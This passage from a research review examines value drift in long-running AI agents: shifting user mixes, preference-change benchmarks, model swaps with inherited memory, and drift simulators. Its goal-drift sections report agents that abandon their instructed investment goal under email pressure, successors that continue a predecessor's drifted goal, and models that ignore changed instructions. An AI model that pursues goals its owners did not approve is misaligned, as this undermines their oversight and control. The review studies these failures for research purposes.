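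Dividing users into narrower groups helps with this but leaves fewer conversations in each group. With 500 conversations a month in the 40/60 mix, the reweighted rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a single month's data could not reliably distinguish a rate of 3.6% from one of 4.6%.

### Lessons from the early majority

The fourth case in the table could come from a single note. Suppose the agent advises customers of a tool shop. In January most of them are professional builders who complain about basic safety warnings, so the agent writes, "Customers know the safety steps. Leave them out." The note does no harm to the builders, but it raises the rate of bad advice to newcomers from 10% to 15%, because some of them needed the warnings.

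With January's customers, the note adds one percentage point to the overall rate (from 3.6% to 4.6%). Once newcomers account for 60% of conversations, the note adds three points (from 6.8% to 9.8%). An accelerated experiment that kept January's customers for a whole simulated year would underestimate the harm by two-thirds. The agent would also have less reason to correct the note, since few of its customers would need the missing warnings.

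The note was accurate about the people it described, but the agent wrongly applied it to everyone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls this a scope error when it involves a stored preference. In one of its examples, a user's preference for fast checkout gradually turns into permission to skip purchase confirmation. The survey also notes that benchmarks reward agents for closely following stored preferences, and that none gave credit for correctly dropping one. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a more recent benchmark, partly fills this gap by scoring agents separately on preferences that an event has changed.

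The design of the memory also matters. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent worked through 20 tasks for a user whose food preferences changed along the way. A memory that a language model kept rewriting into a summary earned 0.18 more reward than one that retrieved the past records most similar to the current request. Retrieval by similarity could not rank outdated records lower, but most of the gap came from its failure to find useful records. This comparison covers one user and does not test a memory that many people share.

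### DomusMind and a household whose preferences change

*DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) tests what agents do when a household's preferences change. Agents in EvoArena's preference chains only had to say what a user now wanted, but in DomusMind they have to act on it. Each step represents an hour in a simulated smart home. The simulator may suggest an action, such as turning on a light or unlocking the door for a delivery, and the agent can carry it out, ask the resident first, delay or do nothing.

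Two hidden numbers between 0 and 1 describe the resident. One is tolerance for automation, α, and the other is sensitivity about privacy, π. The probability that the resident approves of a suggestion is

b + w₁α − w₂π,

kept between 0 and 1. Here b depends on the type of action, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and the last term applies only to sensitive actions such as unlocking a door. A step succeeds if the agent carries out an action the resident approves of and the device works, or if it doesn't carry out an action the resident would reject.

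In the main test, the resident suddenly becomes less tolerant of automation and more sensitive about privacy around step 90, on the fourth simulated day. The old preferences return around step 320. Xu, Wan and Xue compared four policies. One followed a fixed rule, another learned the resident's preferences at the start and then stopped, a third kept learning and asked the resident when uncertain, and the fourth could see the two hidden numbers. The table gives average results when only preferences changed.

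| Policy | Success overall | Success just before the change | Success after the change | Share of suggestions it asked about | Unapproved actions per 100 sensitive suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 25% | 0.0 |
| Learned once | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 19% | 10.6 |
| Kept learning | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 76% | 1.0 |
| Saw the hidden numbers | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 44% | 14.5 |

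The policy that stopped learning did worst after the change, although its results varied enough between runs that it may have trailed the fixed rule only by chance. The policy that kept learning did best, but it asked the resident about three in every four suggestions. It did better than the policy that saw the hidden numbers because those numbers give only a probability of approval, and asking reveals the actual answer. Its success therefore shows the value of asking at least as much as that of learning.

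The unapproved actions are harder to link to changing preferences. The policy that learned once had the same rate, 10.6 per 100 sensitive suggestions, in a separate test where only the devices became less reliable and the resident's preferences stayed the same. The policy that saw the hidden numbers had an even higher rate in that test, 25.4, because it never asked.

All four policies in the table are simple programs. Xu, Wan and Xue also describe a policy that runs on a language model, but the table leaves it out. The strong changes were abrupt, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies would handle a preference that shifts over months, though the benchmark allows gradual change. The household has only one set of preferences. Xu, Wan and Xue acknowledge that a home with several residents would need more than one set, and that the agent would then have to decide whom to ask. If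 a cautious lodger moved in and the agent could not tell the residents apart, the change would look the same as one resident becoming more cautious.

### How well simulated users match real ones

A short experiment usually needs simulated people to represent a changing mix of users. *LifeSim* (2026) simulates people's lives and the requests that arise from them, in 1,200 scenarios across eight areas of life. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the simulator that plays the user also rates how well the agent met the user's preference, though without the memory it has built up. If the simulator misrepresents what real people want, its requests and ratings are likely to be wrong in the same way.

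Varying the scenarios doesn't make the proportions of users realistic, and getting the proportions right at the start isn't enough either. The AutoVend simulator predicted total sales well but sales at individual machines badly, and a simulator could likewise get the overall result right but the results for each group of users wrong. Suppose a simulator makes the agent's rate of bad advice 3% with experienced users and 6% with newcomers, when the real rates are 2% and 10%. With the 80/20 mix, it gives the correct overall rate of 3.6%. With the 40/60 mix, it gives 4.8%, when the true rate is 6.8%. Checking the simulator against the first month of real use would not reveal the problem.

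Researchers can use usage studies to partly check the proportions. Chatterji and colleagues published most of their classification prompts, along with labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. A researcher could run the same prompts on simulated messages and measure how much their mix of topics differs from the real one. This would not show whether simulated people react to bad advice as real people do.

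The way simulated users write could also distort results. In Anthropic's June data, Claude's replies took about one more year of education to understand than the prompts they answered, and Anthropic suggests that this is partly because people write tersely. A language model playing a newcomer may therefore ask clearer questions than a real newcomer would. The agent would then make fewer mistakes with simulated newcomers than with real ones, whose share of users is growing.

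## What happens when the base model is replaced but the memory stays?

An agent's users usually change a few at a time, while its base model changes all at once, often because the developer retires the old one. After a swap, the new model reads notes that the old model wrote about its own work. Few agents that work for a year will avoid a swap, but an accelerated experiment that lasts an afternoon rarely includes one.

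### Why owners replace models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company's models will stop working. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that ran the Project Vend shop, on 30 November, fourteen months after the model's release. Several earlier retirements also came about two months after the notice. A business that built an agent on Sonnet 4.5 in March 2026 therefore had to find another model within nine months. Anthropic does not expect to retire Claude Opus 4.6 before 5 February 2027, a year after its release. OpenAI's schedule is similar. A table in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and lists GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement.

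Anthropic and OpenAI give practical reasons for retiring models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public and acknowledges that retirement limits research. An OpenAI email, which a user copied into the forum post *Deprecation notice*, cites reliability and a simpler choice of models.

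Owners also replace models by choice. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) lists ability, speed, cost and safety among the reasons. New versions can arrive within weeks of each other. According to *OpenAI API models*, a page on the community-run tracker endoflife.date, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. An owner can also lose access to a model that still exists, for example if the provider stops serving the owner's country.

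Swaps are most frequent in agents that use a router, which is software that sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Such an agent may change models several times a day, and each model continues from the other's work.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. Someone who had run an agent on GPT-4 that spring might have concluded that three months of experience, rather than an update to the model, had made it more reserved.

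OpenAI now promises to notify affected customers of model retirements by email and in its documentation. But developers can still call some models by a name that doesn't specify a version. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then refer to. If a provider redirects such a name, the agent gets a new base model without its owner changing anything.

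### Old habits in a new model

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model continues another's work, using tasks from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six compatible products from a shared budget, one per session. In the travel tasks, it adds one traveler per session to an existing trip, and the new traveler may want to join someone else's dinner. In the search tasks, a series of smaller questions leads up to a hard one. Before each new session, the agent reads the full record of the earlier ones, including the reasoning.

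In separate runs, the researchers replaced the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. They measured the percentage of the remaining sessions that the new model completed, and compared it with the same model's score when it had also done all the earlier sessions. The models were Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

In shopping, the large Qwen model completed 62.1% of the remaining sessions when it had its own history, but 28.7% when it took over from the small one. The small model completed 12.9% with its own history and 47.5% when it took over from the large one. Across the 18 combinations of models and tasks, the change in the new model's score had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap between the two models' usual scores. Both are calculated by subtracting the new model's own score, which by itself raises the correlation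 but can't explain changes of more than 30 points.

A model that takes over from a weaker one may inherit its mistakes, such as an incompatible product or an overspent budget. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The correlation was still 0.91, but the effects were smaller. The large Qwen model's loss in shopping fell from 33.4 points to 14.5, although only 45 of the 150 shopping sequences qualified for this comparison. Inherited mistakes probably explain part of the loss, and something else in the history explains the rest.

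Choi and colleagues think that the new model copies the old one's habits. To measure this, they counted features of each session, such as the number of words in a search query or how often the reasoning mentioned the budget. Claude Fable 5.1 helped to choose the features, but fixed rules did the counting. Let v_X be the average of a feature for the old model X, v_Y the average for the new model Y when it has its own history, and v_{X→Y} the average for Y when it continues from X. The normalized shift is

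π = (v_{X→Y} − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

A shift of 0 means the new model kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means it matched the old model. The small Qwen model used 3.8 words per product query and the large one 8.2. When the large model replaced the small one, the shift was 0.85, so its queries shrank to about 4.5 words. In the opposite direction the shift was 0.94, and the small model wrote queries of nearly 8 words.

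The large model also became less careful in its reasoning. With its own history, it mentioned checking or verifying something in 32% of its steps, compared with 25% for the small model. After it took over from the small model, the shift was 0.99, so it mentioned checking almost exactly as rarely as the small model had. Its mentions of the budget fell nearly as far. These word counts don't measure the model's values, but an owner who saw an agent stop checking its purchases could easily believe that it had stopped caring about them.

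An inherited habit occasionally helped. In a small set of physics problems, DeepSeek scored 52.7% with the small Qwen model's history and 44.9% with its own. DeepSeek ran out of room before finishing an answer in 6.3% of sessions with the inherited history, compared with 15.2% with its own.

The habits seem to depend on the exact text of the history. In the search tasks, the history often grew too long, and the software replaced the older part with a summary. Most of the measured habits then moved back towards the new model's own.

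### Choosing what to hand over

This suggests that an owner could limit the effect of a swap by editing the history first. Choi and colleagues compared three versions of the history. The raw version kept everything, the pruned version removed the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results, and the third replaced each session with a summary by the large Qwen model. The table gives the average percentage of remaining sessions that the new model completed across shopping, travel and search.

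| Old model → new model | New model with its own history | Raw history | Pruned history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Pruning and summarizing both reduced the transfer of habits. But when a weak model took over from a strong one, they also lowered its score by 40% or more compared with the raw history, perhaps because the editing removed good examples or useful information. A strong model that took over from a weak one did best with summaries, but it still inherited any bad purchases the weak model had made and scored well below what it did with its own history.

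Swaps between commercial models most resemble the pruned case. The standard interfaces for Claude, GPT and Gemini don't give developers the models' raw reasoning, so an owner who switches between them cannot pass that reasoning from the old model to the new one.

DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History) is the researchers' method for agents that switch back and forth between a strong and a weak model. When the strong model takes over, DASH summarizes the weak model's sessions and leaves the strong model's own sessions unchanged. When the weak model takes over, DASH passes on the whole history unchanged. The researchers tested it with swaps after 25%, 50% and 75% of a run. On shopping tasks with the two Qwen models, starting with the small one, agents scored 23.5% with raw histories, 27.2% with everything summarized at each switch to the strong model, and 32.3% with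 DASH.

DASH beat raw histories in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order, by between 0.6 and 18.6 points. It beat the simpler summaries in only 11 of the 16, usually by a small margin. The researchers ran each setting once.

DASH assumes that the owner knows which model is stronger, meaning better at the task. For value drift, the useful question is which model behaved better. A capable model that had learned to mislead suppliers would count as the stronger one, so DASH would pass on its record word for word.

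### What the old model's notes leave out

Choi and colleagues gave each new model the record itself. Many agents keep only notes, and the new model then depends on what the old one thought worth writing down. Goyal and Ray compared four ways of storing the same history:

- the full transcript
- chunks of the transcript, from which a search picks a few for each question
- notes that a model writes to compress the history
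- a knowledge graph with a fixed schema, which stores each fact in a set form such as "project A – deadline – date"

The experiment used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. The names and answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training and a program could score the answers exactly. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote notes and graphs, and each then answered questions using its own memory and the other's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

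| Kind of memory | Model answering | With its own memory | With the other model's memory | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6 | 47.5 | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2 | 33.9 | −13.28 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6 | 84.5 | −0.11 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8 | 98.8 | +0.02 |

Accuracy with notes depended mostly on which model had written them. It was about 47% with Qwen's notes, whichever model read them, and 34% to 38% with Llama's. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the facts needed for the answers and Llama's only 64.5%. Goyal and Ray estimate that 80% of errors with notes came from the writing stage. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help, so the main problem was missing information, not unfamiliar wording.

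When the agent's base model is swapped from Llama to Qwen, the share of questions it answers correctly falls from 37.6% to 33.9%. Its owner might decide that Qwen is slightly worse, although Qwen would have reached 47.2% if it had kept the notes itself from the start. After a swap from Qwen to Llama, accuracy hardly changes, and Qwen's good notes hide the fact that Llama writes worse ones. As Llama adds its own notes, the agent could slowly decline, which would look like a gradual effect of experience.

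The fixed schema worked well partly because Goyal and Ray designed it around the facts in these histories. It is also less suited to storing conclusions that could change an agent's values. For example, Herd's agent, which decides that "people" includes some animals, would need a field for that conclusion. Free-form notes can hold it, but whether it is kept depends on the model that writes and rewrites the notes.

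A memory can also be complete and still be hard to search. In the version with transcript chunks, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers so that software can find chunks similar in meaning to a question. Goyal and Ray upgraded this model and compared three indexes. Answers were correct 42.6% of the time with the old index and 54.5% with a fully rebuilt one. An index with half its entries from each version achieved less than half of that gain, at 47.5%. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so mixing them caused no error message. The mixed index also did better than the old one, so an owner who checked only for a drop in accuracy would find nothing wrong.

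The researchers also tried to repair inherited notes until the new model did at least 90% as well as with notes of its own. Without the original history, this failed for all 48 histories in both directions because the missing facts could not be recovered. With the original history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama succeeded in none because it always reached its output limit before finishing. Rebuilding the search index worked every time and cost about a cent.

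Before collecting the main data, Goyal and Ray saved a plan with four tests, each requiring an effect of more than five points. In the two that passed, the half-migrated index scored 6.95 points lower than the rebuilt one, and repair with the original history beat repair without it by 8.90. For the other two, Goyal and Ray predicted that, averaged over both swap directions, notes would lose performance and would lose more than the fixed schema. Both tests failed because the gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other, leaving averages near zero. The shifts of +9.91 and −13.28 are therefore not confirmed predictions, though they are far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

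The study tested only one pair of small, fairly old models on scripted histories. A current model would probably leave less out of its notes. But owners usually replace a weaker model with a stronger one, which is the direction in which inherited notes did harm.

### Inheriting a goal

Losing facts and picking up search habits are failures of competence. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a new model also adopts the previous model's changed goal. It used a simulation that Arike, Donoway and colleagues had built for a single model in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025).

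The agent manages investments for a fictional fund called Apex Capital. At each step, which represents a quarter of a year, it receives money, reads news and emails, and buys or sells stocks. Its instructions are to pursue only one goal, such as maximizing profit. The available stocks are either profitable and polluting or clean and less profitable, so maximizing profit conflicts with reducing emissions. Some emails and articles criticize the fund for its emissions. Once the agent starts buying clean stocks, others praise it. None of these messages contains a direct instruction to change its goal.

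Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and each drifted from its goal to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra software around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also found evidence that agents increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier actions as the record of those actions grew.

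Menon and colleagues measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money.

If the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. An agent told to maximize profit would score 0.2 if it had 20% of its money in clean stocks.

The newer models showed almost no drift during 30 steps under pressure, but GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did drift. The researchers had each newer model continue from the record of one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten steps, with the same instructions and continued pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

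In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to reduce emissions until the fund met a target and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the emissions phase and the next ten steps, and then newer models took over. After a 16-step emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps, and after a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the inherited clean stocks.

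This last result may not reflect a change of goal. In a similar run in which Qwen3-235B had done all the work itself, it recognized that its goal was now profit but didn't sell its poor performers because it had no explicit order to. In the earlier test, adding a sentence about money already invested to the instructions let GPT-5-mini recover fully but helped the other models little. A new model that is unsure whether it may reverse its predecessor's decisions looks the same on this measure as one that agrees with them.

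Another experiment resembles the shop whose owner changed a rule in June. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make minimizing emissions its goal, without telling it about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Sonnet usually did. In one run, the reasoning version called its earlier investments the opposite of its mandate and decided to sell them all. Each model was continuing its own record, so old behavior can override new instructions even when the base model is not replaced.

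A tendency to follow instructions did not reliably protect models from drift. When the researchers gave each model one goal in its standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message, the two GPT-5 models always followed the standing instructions. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, yet it had readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. An evaluator who tests only whether a new model obeys its instructions could therefore choose one that easily adopts its predecessor's drift.

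The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. When newer models replaced GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting patients is simpler than managing a portfolio, and that models may also prefer some values to others.

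In the emergency room, an agent that puts the sickest patients first counts as having drifted, though many people would think its conduct had improved. The score measures how far an agent departs from its instructions, so a high score is evidence of changed values only if the agent was willing to follow those instructions at the start.

The main result for value drift is that replacing the model doesn't reliably reset an agent. If an agent's standards have slipped over several months, its owner might install a new model partly to fix that, but the new model might continue the same way. Testing the new model on its own would miss the problem, because most of these models kept to the goal when they started with an empty record.

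### A transcript is not months of memory

Menon and colleagues measured goals but gave the new model a full transcript, while Goyal and Ray used notes but measured facts. So these studies leave open whether a drifted goal would carry over to a new model through an agent's notes.

Notes might carry over less of the drift than a transcript would. A transcript contains dozens of examples of the old model's behavior in its own words, and Choi and colleagues found that summarizing them made the new model copy them less. The old model might also leave the reasoning that led it to drift out of its notes, just as Llama left out more than a third of the facts it needed.

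But notes might also make drift harder to correct. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had written, "Apex Capital now favors low-emission companies." A new model that read only this sentence could not tell that the change had come from a few critical emails, or that nobody had approved it. It might mistake such a short, confident note for a manager's decision. A new model with the transcript could compare every trade with the instructions, as the reasoning version of Sonnet did after its goal changed.

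The proportion of drifted memories would also differ in real use. In the trading experiment, the new model read one long record, which the researchers had chosen because it contained drift. After months of real use, an agent would have a few drifted memories among thousands of ordinary ones, and it would retrieve only some of these memories for each task. The dilution may not help much, since *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that a small share of biased memories had nearly the full effect on tool settings. The trading experiment shows how models respond to a drifted record, but it doesn't measure how often real agents produce one.

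The trading record also covers seven and a half years, but it is less like long experience than that length suggests. The old model made only thirty rounds of decisions, one per quarter, under the same kind of pressure throughout. It never met a new colleague, a changed tool or a customer who had grown used to it. If an agent drifted because the world around it had changed, its notes might contain better reasons for its conduct, and those reasons could still persuade a new model.

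Finally, Menon and colleagues observed the new models for only ten steps. Some were still recovering when the run ended, so their change may not have been lasting, as value drift requires. Over ten steps, a model that needed twenty to sell its predecessor's clean stocks would look much like one that would never sell them.

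## How can gradual change be built into a short experiment?

A model swap is easy to include in a short experiment, since the researcher only has to change the model and keep the agent's notes. For slower changes, the researcher also has to plan what the world will turn into and how many of the agent's steps the change should take.

### Mixing an old world with a new one

Software for testing classifiers can already produce gradual drift. It generates artificial examples from one source and slowly replaces them with examples from another. In scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.ConceptDriftStream*, a tool in a Python library, the probability that example number t comes from the new source is

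f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w)),

where p is the midpoint of the change and w is its width. The default settings are p = 5,000 and w = 1,000. At example 4,500 the exponent equals 2, so f is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The share of new examples reaches 50% at example 5,000 and 88% at example 5,500.

The width is easy to misread because the change continues past the end of the window. According to the guide to CapyMOA's *GradualDrift*, which uses the same curve in another library, about 12% of examples at the end of the window still come from the old source, and a few keep appearing well beyond it. Gomes and Bifet (2017) teach the method for a program called MOA in *Tutorial 5*, but they write that every example comes from the new source once the window is over. Their first demonstration uses 100,000 examples, with p = 50,000 and w = 20,000. By the formula, about 12% of examples are still old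 at number 60,000, where the window ends, and about 2% at number 70,000. A researcher who began measuring an agent's settled behavior at the end of the window would still be drawing about one request in eight from the old source.

The formula also connects the width to the measures of drift. If the total variation distance between the two sources is D, the distance between the mixtures at any two moments is D times the difference in f. Because f rises fastest at the midpoint, by about 1/w per example, the drift rate peaks at D/w. For the support agent whose share of billing questions falls from 60% to 40%, D is 0.2. With the default width, the mix moves by up to 0.0002 per request, compared with about 0.00003 in a real year with 20 requests a day. To match the real rate, w would have to be about 7,300, the number of requests in the whole year. CapyMOA also offers a straight-line ramp, which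 suits such a steady change better, because the S-shaped curve would already be 12% of the way along at the first request.

Mixing works well for changes in who is asking or what they ask about, but badly for rules. Suppose a simulator drew each return request from a mixture of a shop with a 30-day return period and a shop with a 14-day one. The agent might learn on Monday that customers can return things after three weeks, on Tuesday that they can't, and on Wednesday that they can again. Real shops don't switch back and forth like this, and the agent's notes would become confused for reasons unrelated to the passage of time. A new rule should arrive all at once, which Gomes and Bifet simulate by setting the width to 1.

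For incremental drift, they change the source itself slightly after every example. One setting controls the size of each step, and another controls the chance that the direction reverses. Similarly, an experimenter could raise the price that simulated customers consider fair by a fraction of a cent per session, with occasional reversals.

*CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) generates examples from a graph of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on its causes through a function such as a small neural network. Part of each value carries over to the next example, whereas many generators draw each example independently. A researcher can create virtual drift by changing how the variables at the start of the graph vary, or real drift by changing one of the functions, and can spread the change over a chosen number of examples. Classifiers tended to lose accuracy after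 real drift and then gradually recover. CaDrift produces rows of numbers, which an agent could not use directly, but they could determine hidden facts, such as a supplier's costs and delivery times, that a language model could then turn into emails.

Artificial drift may be harsher than drift in real data. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues compared five artificial data streams with five based on real records, including card payments, electricity and weather. They trained five kinds of classifier on 400 examples and tested them on 200 examples without drift, 200 with real drift and 200 with virtual drift, repeating this 500 times per stream. In the artificial streams, drift very often lowered performance, and real drift did more damage than virtual drift. The effects were much weaker in the streams based on real records, where virtual drift did slightly more damage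 than real drift for all but one kind of classifier.

Hinder and colleagues also added 200 outdated examples to the training data. This usually made the classifiers worse on artificial streams with real drift. But it usually made them better on the three real datasets whose rules had changed naturally, because the rules had changed so little that the extra data helped. These were small classifiers, but a researcher who tests stale memory in an artificial world will probably also find that old notes do more harm than they would in a real shop, where most of last year's lessons still hold.

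They propose building drift from real records instead. Their method finds stretches of data with little change, shuffles each stretch to remove any remaining drift, and trains a model on each to learn its rule for assigning labels. It can then apply any stretch's rule to any stretch's inputs. A spring stretch and an autumn stretch would give four combinations, including autumn's inputs with spring's rule. An agent experiment could do the same with a shop's old emails and old policies, without training a model, because the policies are already written down.

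### Changing the world in versions

Tools change through releases, so a researcher can also give an agent successive versions of the same world. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, a system that creates these versions automatically. It describes a world as a graph. Each node is a kind of information, such as a user's ID or the contents of an order, and each arrow links two nodes, often representing a tool that leads from one to the other.

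The researchers started with an online shop that had 51 tools and changed it in three steps:

1. **Add a capability.** To let customers buy now and pay later, ProEvolve adds nodes for instalment plans, connects them to the existing ones, and adds tools for checking who is eligible.
2. **Add a shortcut.** An agent that used to look up a user, then the user's orders, then the products in them can now get the purchase history from one tool.
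3. **Remove something.** Some nodes or tools disappear, but another route stays open where the tasks need one.

At each step, a language model examines the current graph and proposes an edit, and the system writes the code. The system then checks that the graph is still consistent, that the code passes its tests, and that the result matches the proposed edit. Li and colleagues produced 50 histories of four versions each, including the original shop, with 15 tasks per version. About 96% of the versions had no faults in the tools themselves. Each edit leaves the rest of the shop unchanged, so successive versions are similar. The 200 versions contain 384 different tools in total, so each history adds an average of at least six or seven tools to the original 51.

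Each task has several stages, and a simulated user moves to the next stage only when the agent has found the facts the current stage requires. The table gives the average share of stages completed.

| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcut added | Something removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
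| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Four of the five models did worse after the removal than in the original shop. GPT-5's tool calls per task rose from 8.1 to 20.6, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer worked.

ProEvolve makes one controlled edit between versions and therefore treats each change in score as a measurement of a separate ability, such as coping with a removal. But it also generates new tasks for each version, so a score may change because the tasks became easier or harder. Repeating the same tasks in every version would help, at least for tasks that remain possible.

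Li and colleagues also let agents read records from earlier versions. Most models then made fewer tool calls but did no better on the tasks, and some did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with full records and got worse with summaries, perhaps because the summaries described some tools as still available when they weren't.

The versions have no dates, so a researcher using them to simulate a year must decide how many sessions the agent spends in each. ProEvolve also leaves company policies, permissions and users' behavior unchanged, though Li and colleagues plan to add such changes. These parts of the world probably matter more for value drift than the number of tools does.

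### Worlds that change by their own rules

A simulator can also include rules that keep changing the world, so the researcher doesn't have to schedule each event. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the agent's record of past actions and leaves only its instructions and a notes file it can edit, so the agent depends on its notes to remember earlier weeks.

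The company's customers belong to 26 groups. Each group's willingness to pay and demands for quality shift at their own pace. The economy follows a hidden index that random shocks push up or down and that tends to return to a slow wave:

next index = index + η × (wave − index) + shock,

where η sets how quickly it returns. Growth in the economy affects how many people sign up and how much they will pay, but the agent sees only delayed averages of the index. Competitors also launch better products at random intervals, which raises customers' expectations. These launches tend to get bigger as the run goes on.

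Some of the competition depends on the agent, because rivals can copy a random share of its improvements. A study of change that happens whatever the agent does should switch this copying off. Chen and colleagues tried that setting and others with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weaker competition generally made the task easier, and removing competitors made it much easier. The simulator also uses separate random number generators for different components, so an agent's choices in one area don't alter the random events in another. With copying off, two agents could face the same economy and product launches while making quite different decisions.

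Only three of the 16 models ever finished with more than $1 million. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million, but a simple program that kept the same prices and targeted the same customer group throughout ended with $15.8 million. The program had an advantage, because the researchers chose its settings by trying 24 combinations in the same simulated world and told it the best advertising channel, which the agents had to discover. Still, the changes were mild enough for a well-chosen fixed plan to succeed for 500 days, so a good result in this world isn't evidence that an agent adapted.

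*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its simulated change on real records. An agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and can act twice a day. The 98,843 products it can choose from, and the daily orders for each one from June 2025 to May 2026, come from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The simulator starts from these orders and adjusts them for the agent's price, the shop's rating and how long the product has been on sale. Demand for fans and hot-water bags therefore follows real seasons, and total orders rise during shopping festivals.

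Suppliers in MerchantBench change only temporarily. They may raise a price, withdraw a product or ship late, but they always return to their usual state. Shi and colleagues chose this design to prevent lasting drift. No supplier can therefore become slowly less reliable over the year, so the simulator cannot be used to test whether an agent would gradually become harsher towards such a supplier.

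| Part of the world | CEO-Bench | MerchantBench |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Tastes shift by formula, at a different pace in each group | Real daily orders for each product |
| Economy and calendar | A hidden index with a slow wave and random shocks | Real seasons and shopping festivals |
| Other businesses | Competitors raise customers' expectations, partly by copying the agent | Suppliers' problems come and go |
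| Rules, tools and base model | Fixed | Fixed |

The best combination of model and agent software in MerchantBench ended with 27.3% of the average final wealth of three human players, none of whom had run an online shop. The humans kept changing their products to suit the season. On average, their products ranked at the 56th percentile of the catalogue for that month's demand in June, and above the 80th in December and January. Most agents improved less, or less consistently.

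Some agents also became less active. Qwen3.7-Max, running on the better-performing software, used its tools in 62% of its opportunities to act early in the year and 37% late in the year. In one run it misremembered when the simulation would end and stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days left. That kind of error could happen just as easily in a world that doesn't change.

### Replaying the past

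MerchantBench uses replay for its demand data, presenting real records in their original order but faster than they first appeared. The records already contain a rate of change, so the researcher doesn't have to invent one.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers on five sets of dated records that changed naturally over time, including American school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013. In the main test, a model is trained on records up to a certain date and tested on later ones. A second test moves through the dates in order, training a model at each one and testing it on the next few, which is closer to the conditions an agent works under. The table gives scores from the main test with ordinary training.

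| Task | Score on records from the training period | Score on later records |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a person in a yearbook photograph | 98.0 | 79.5 |
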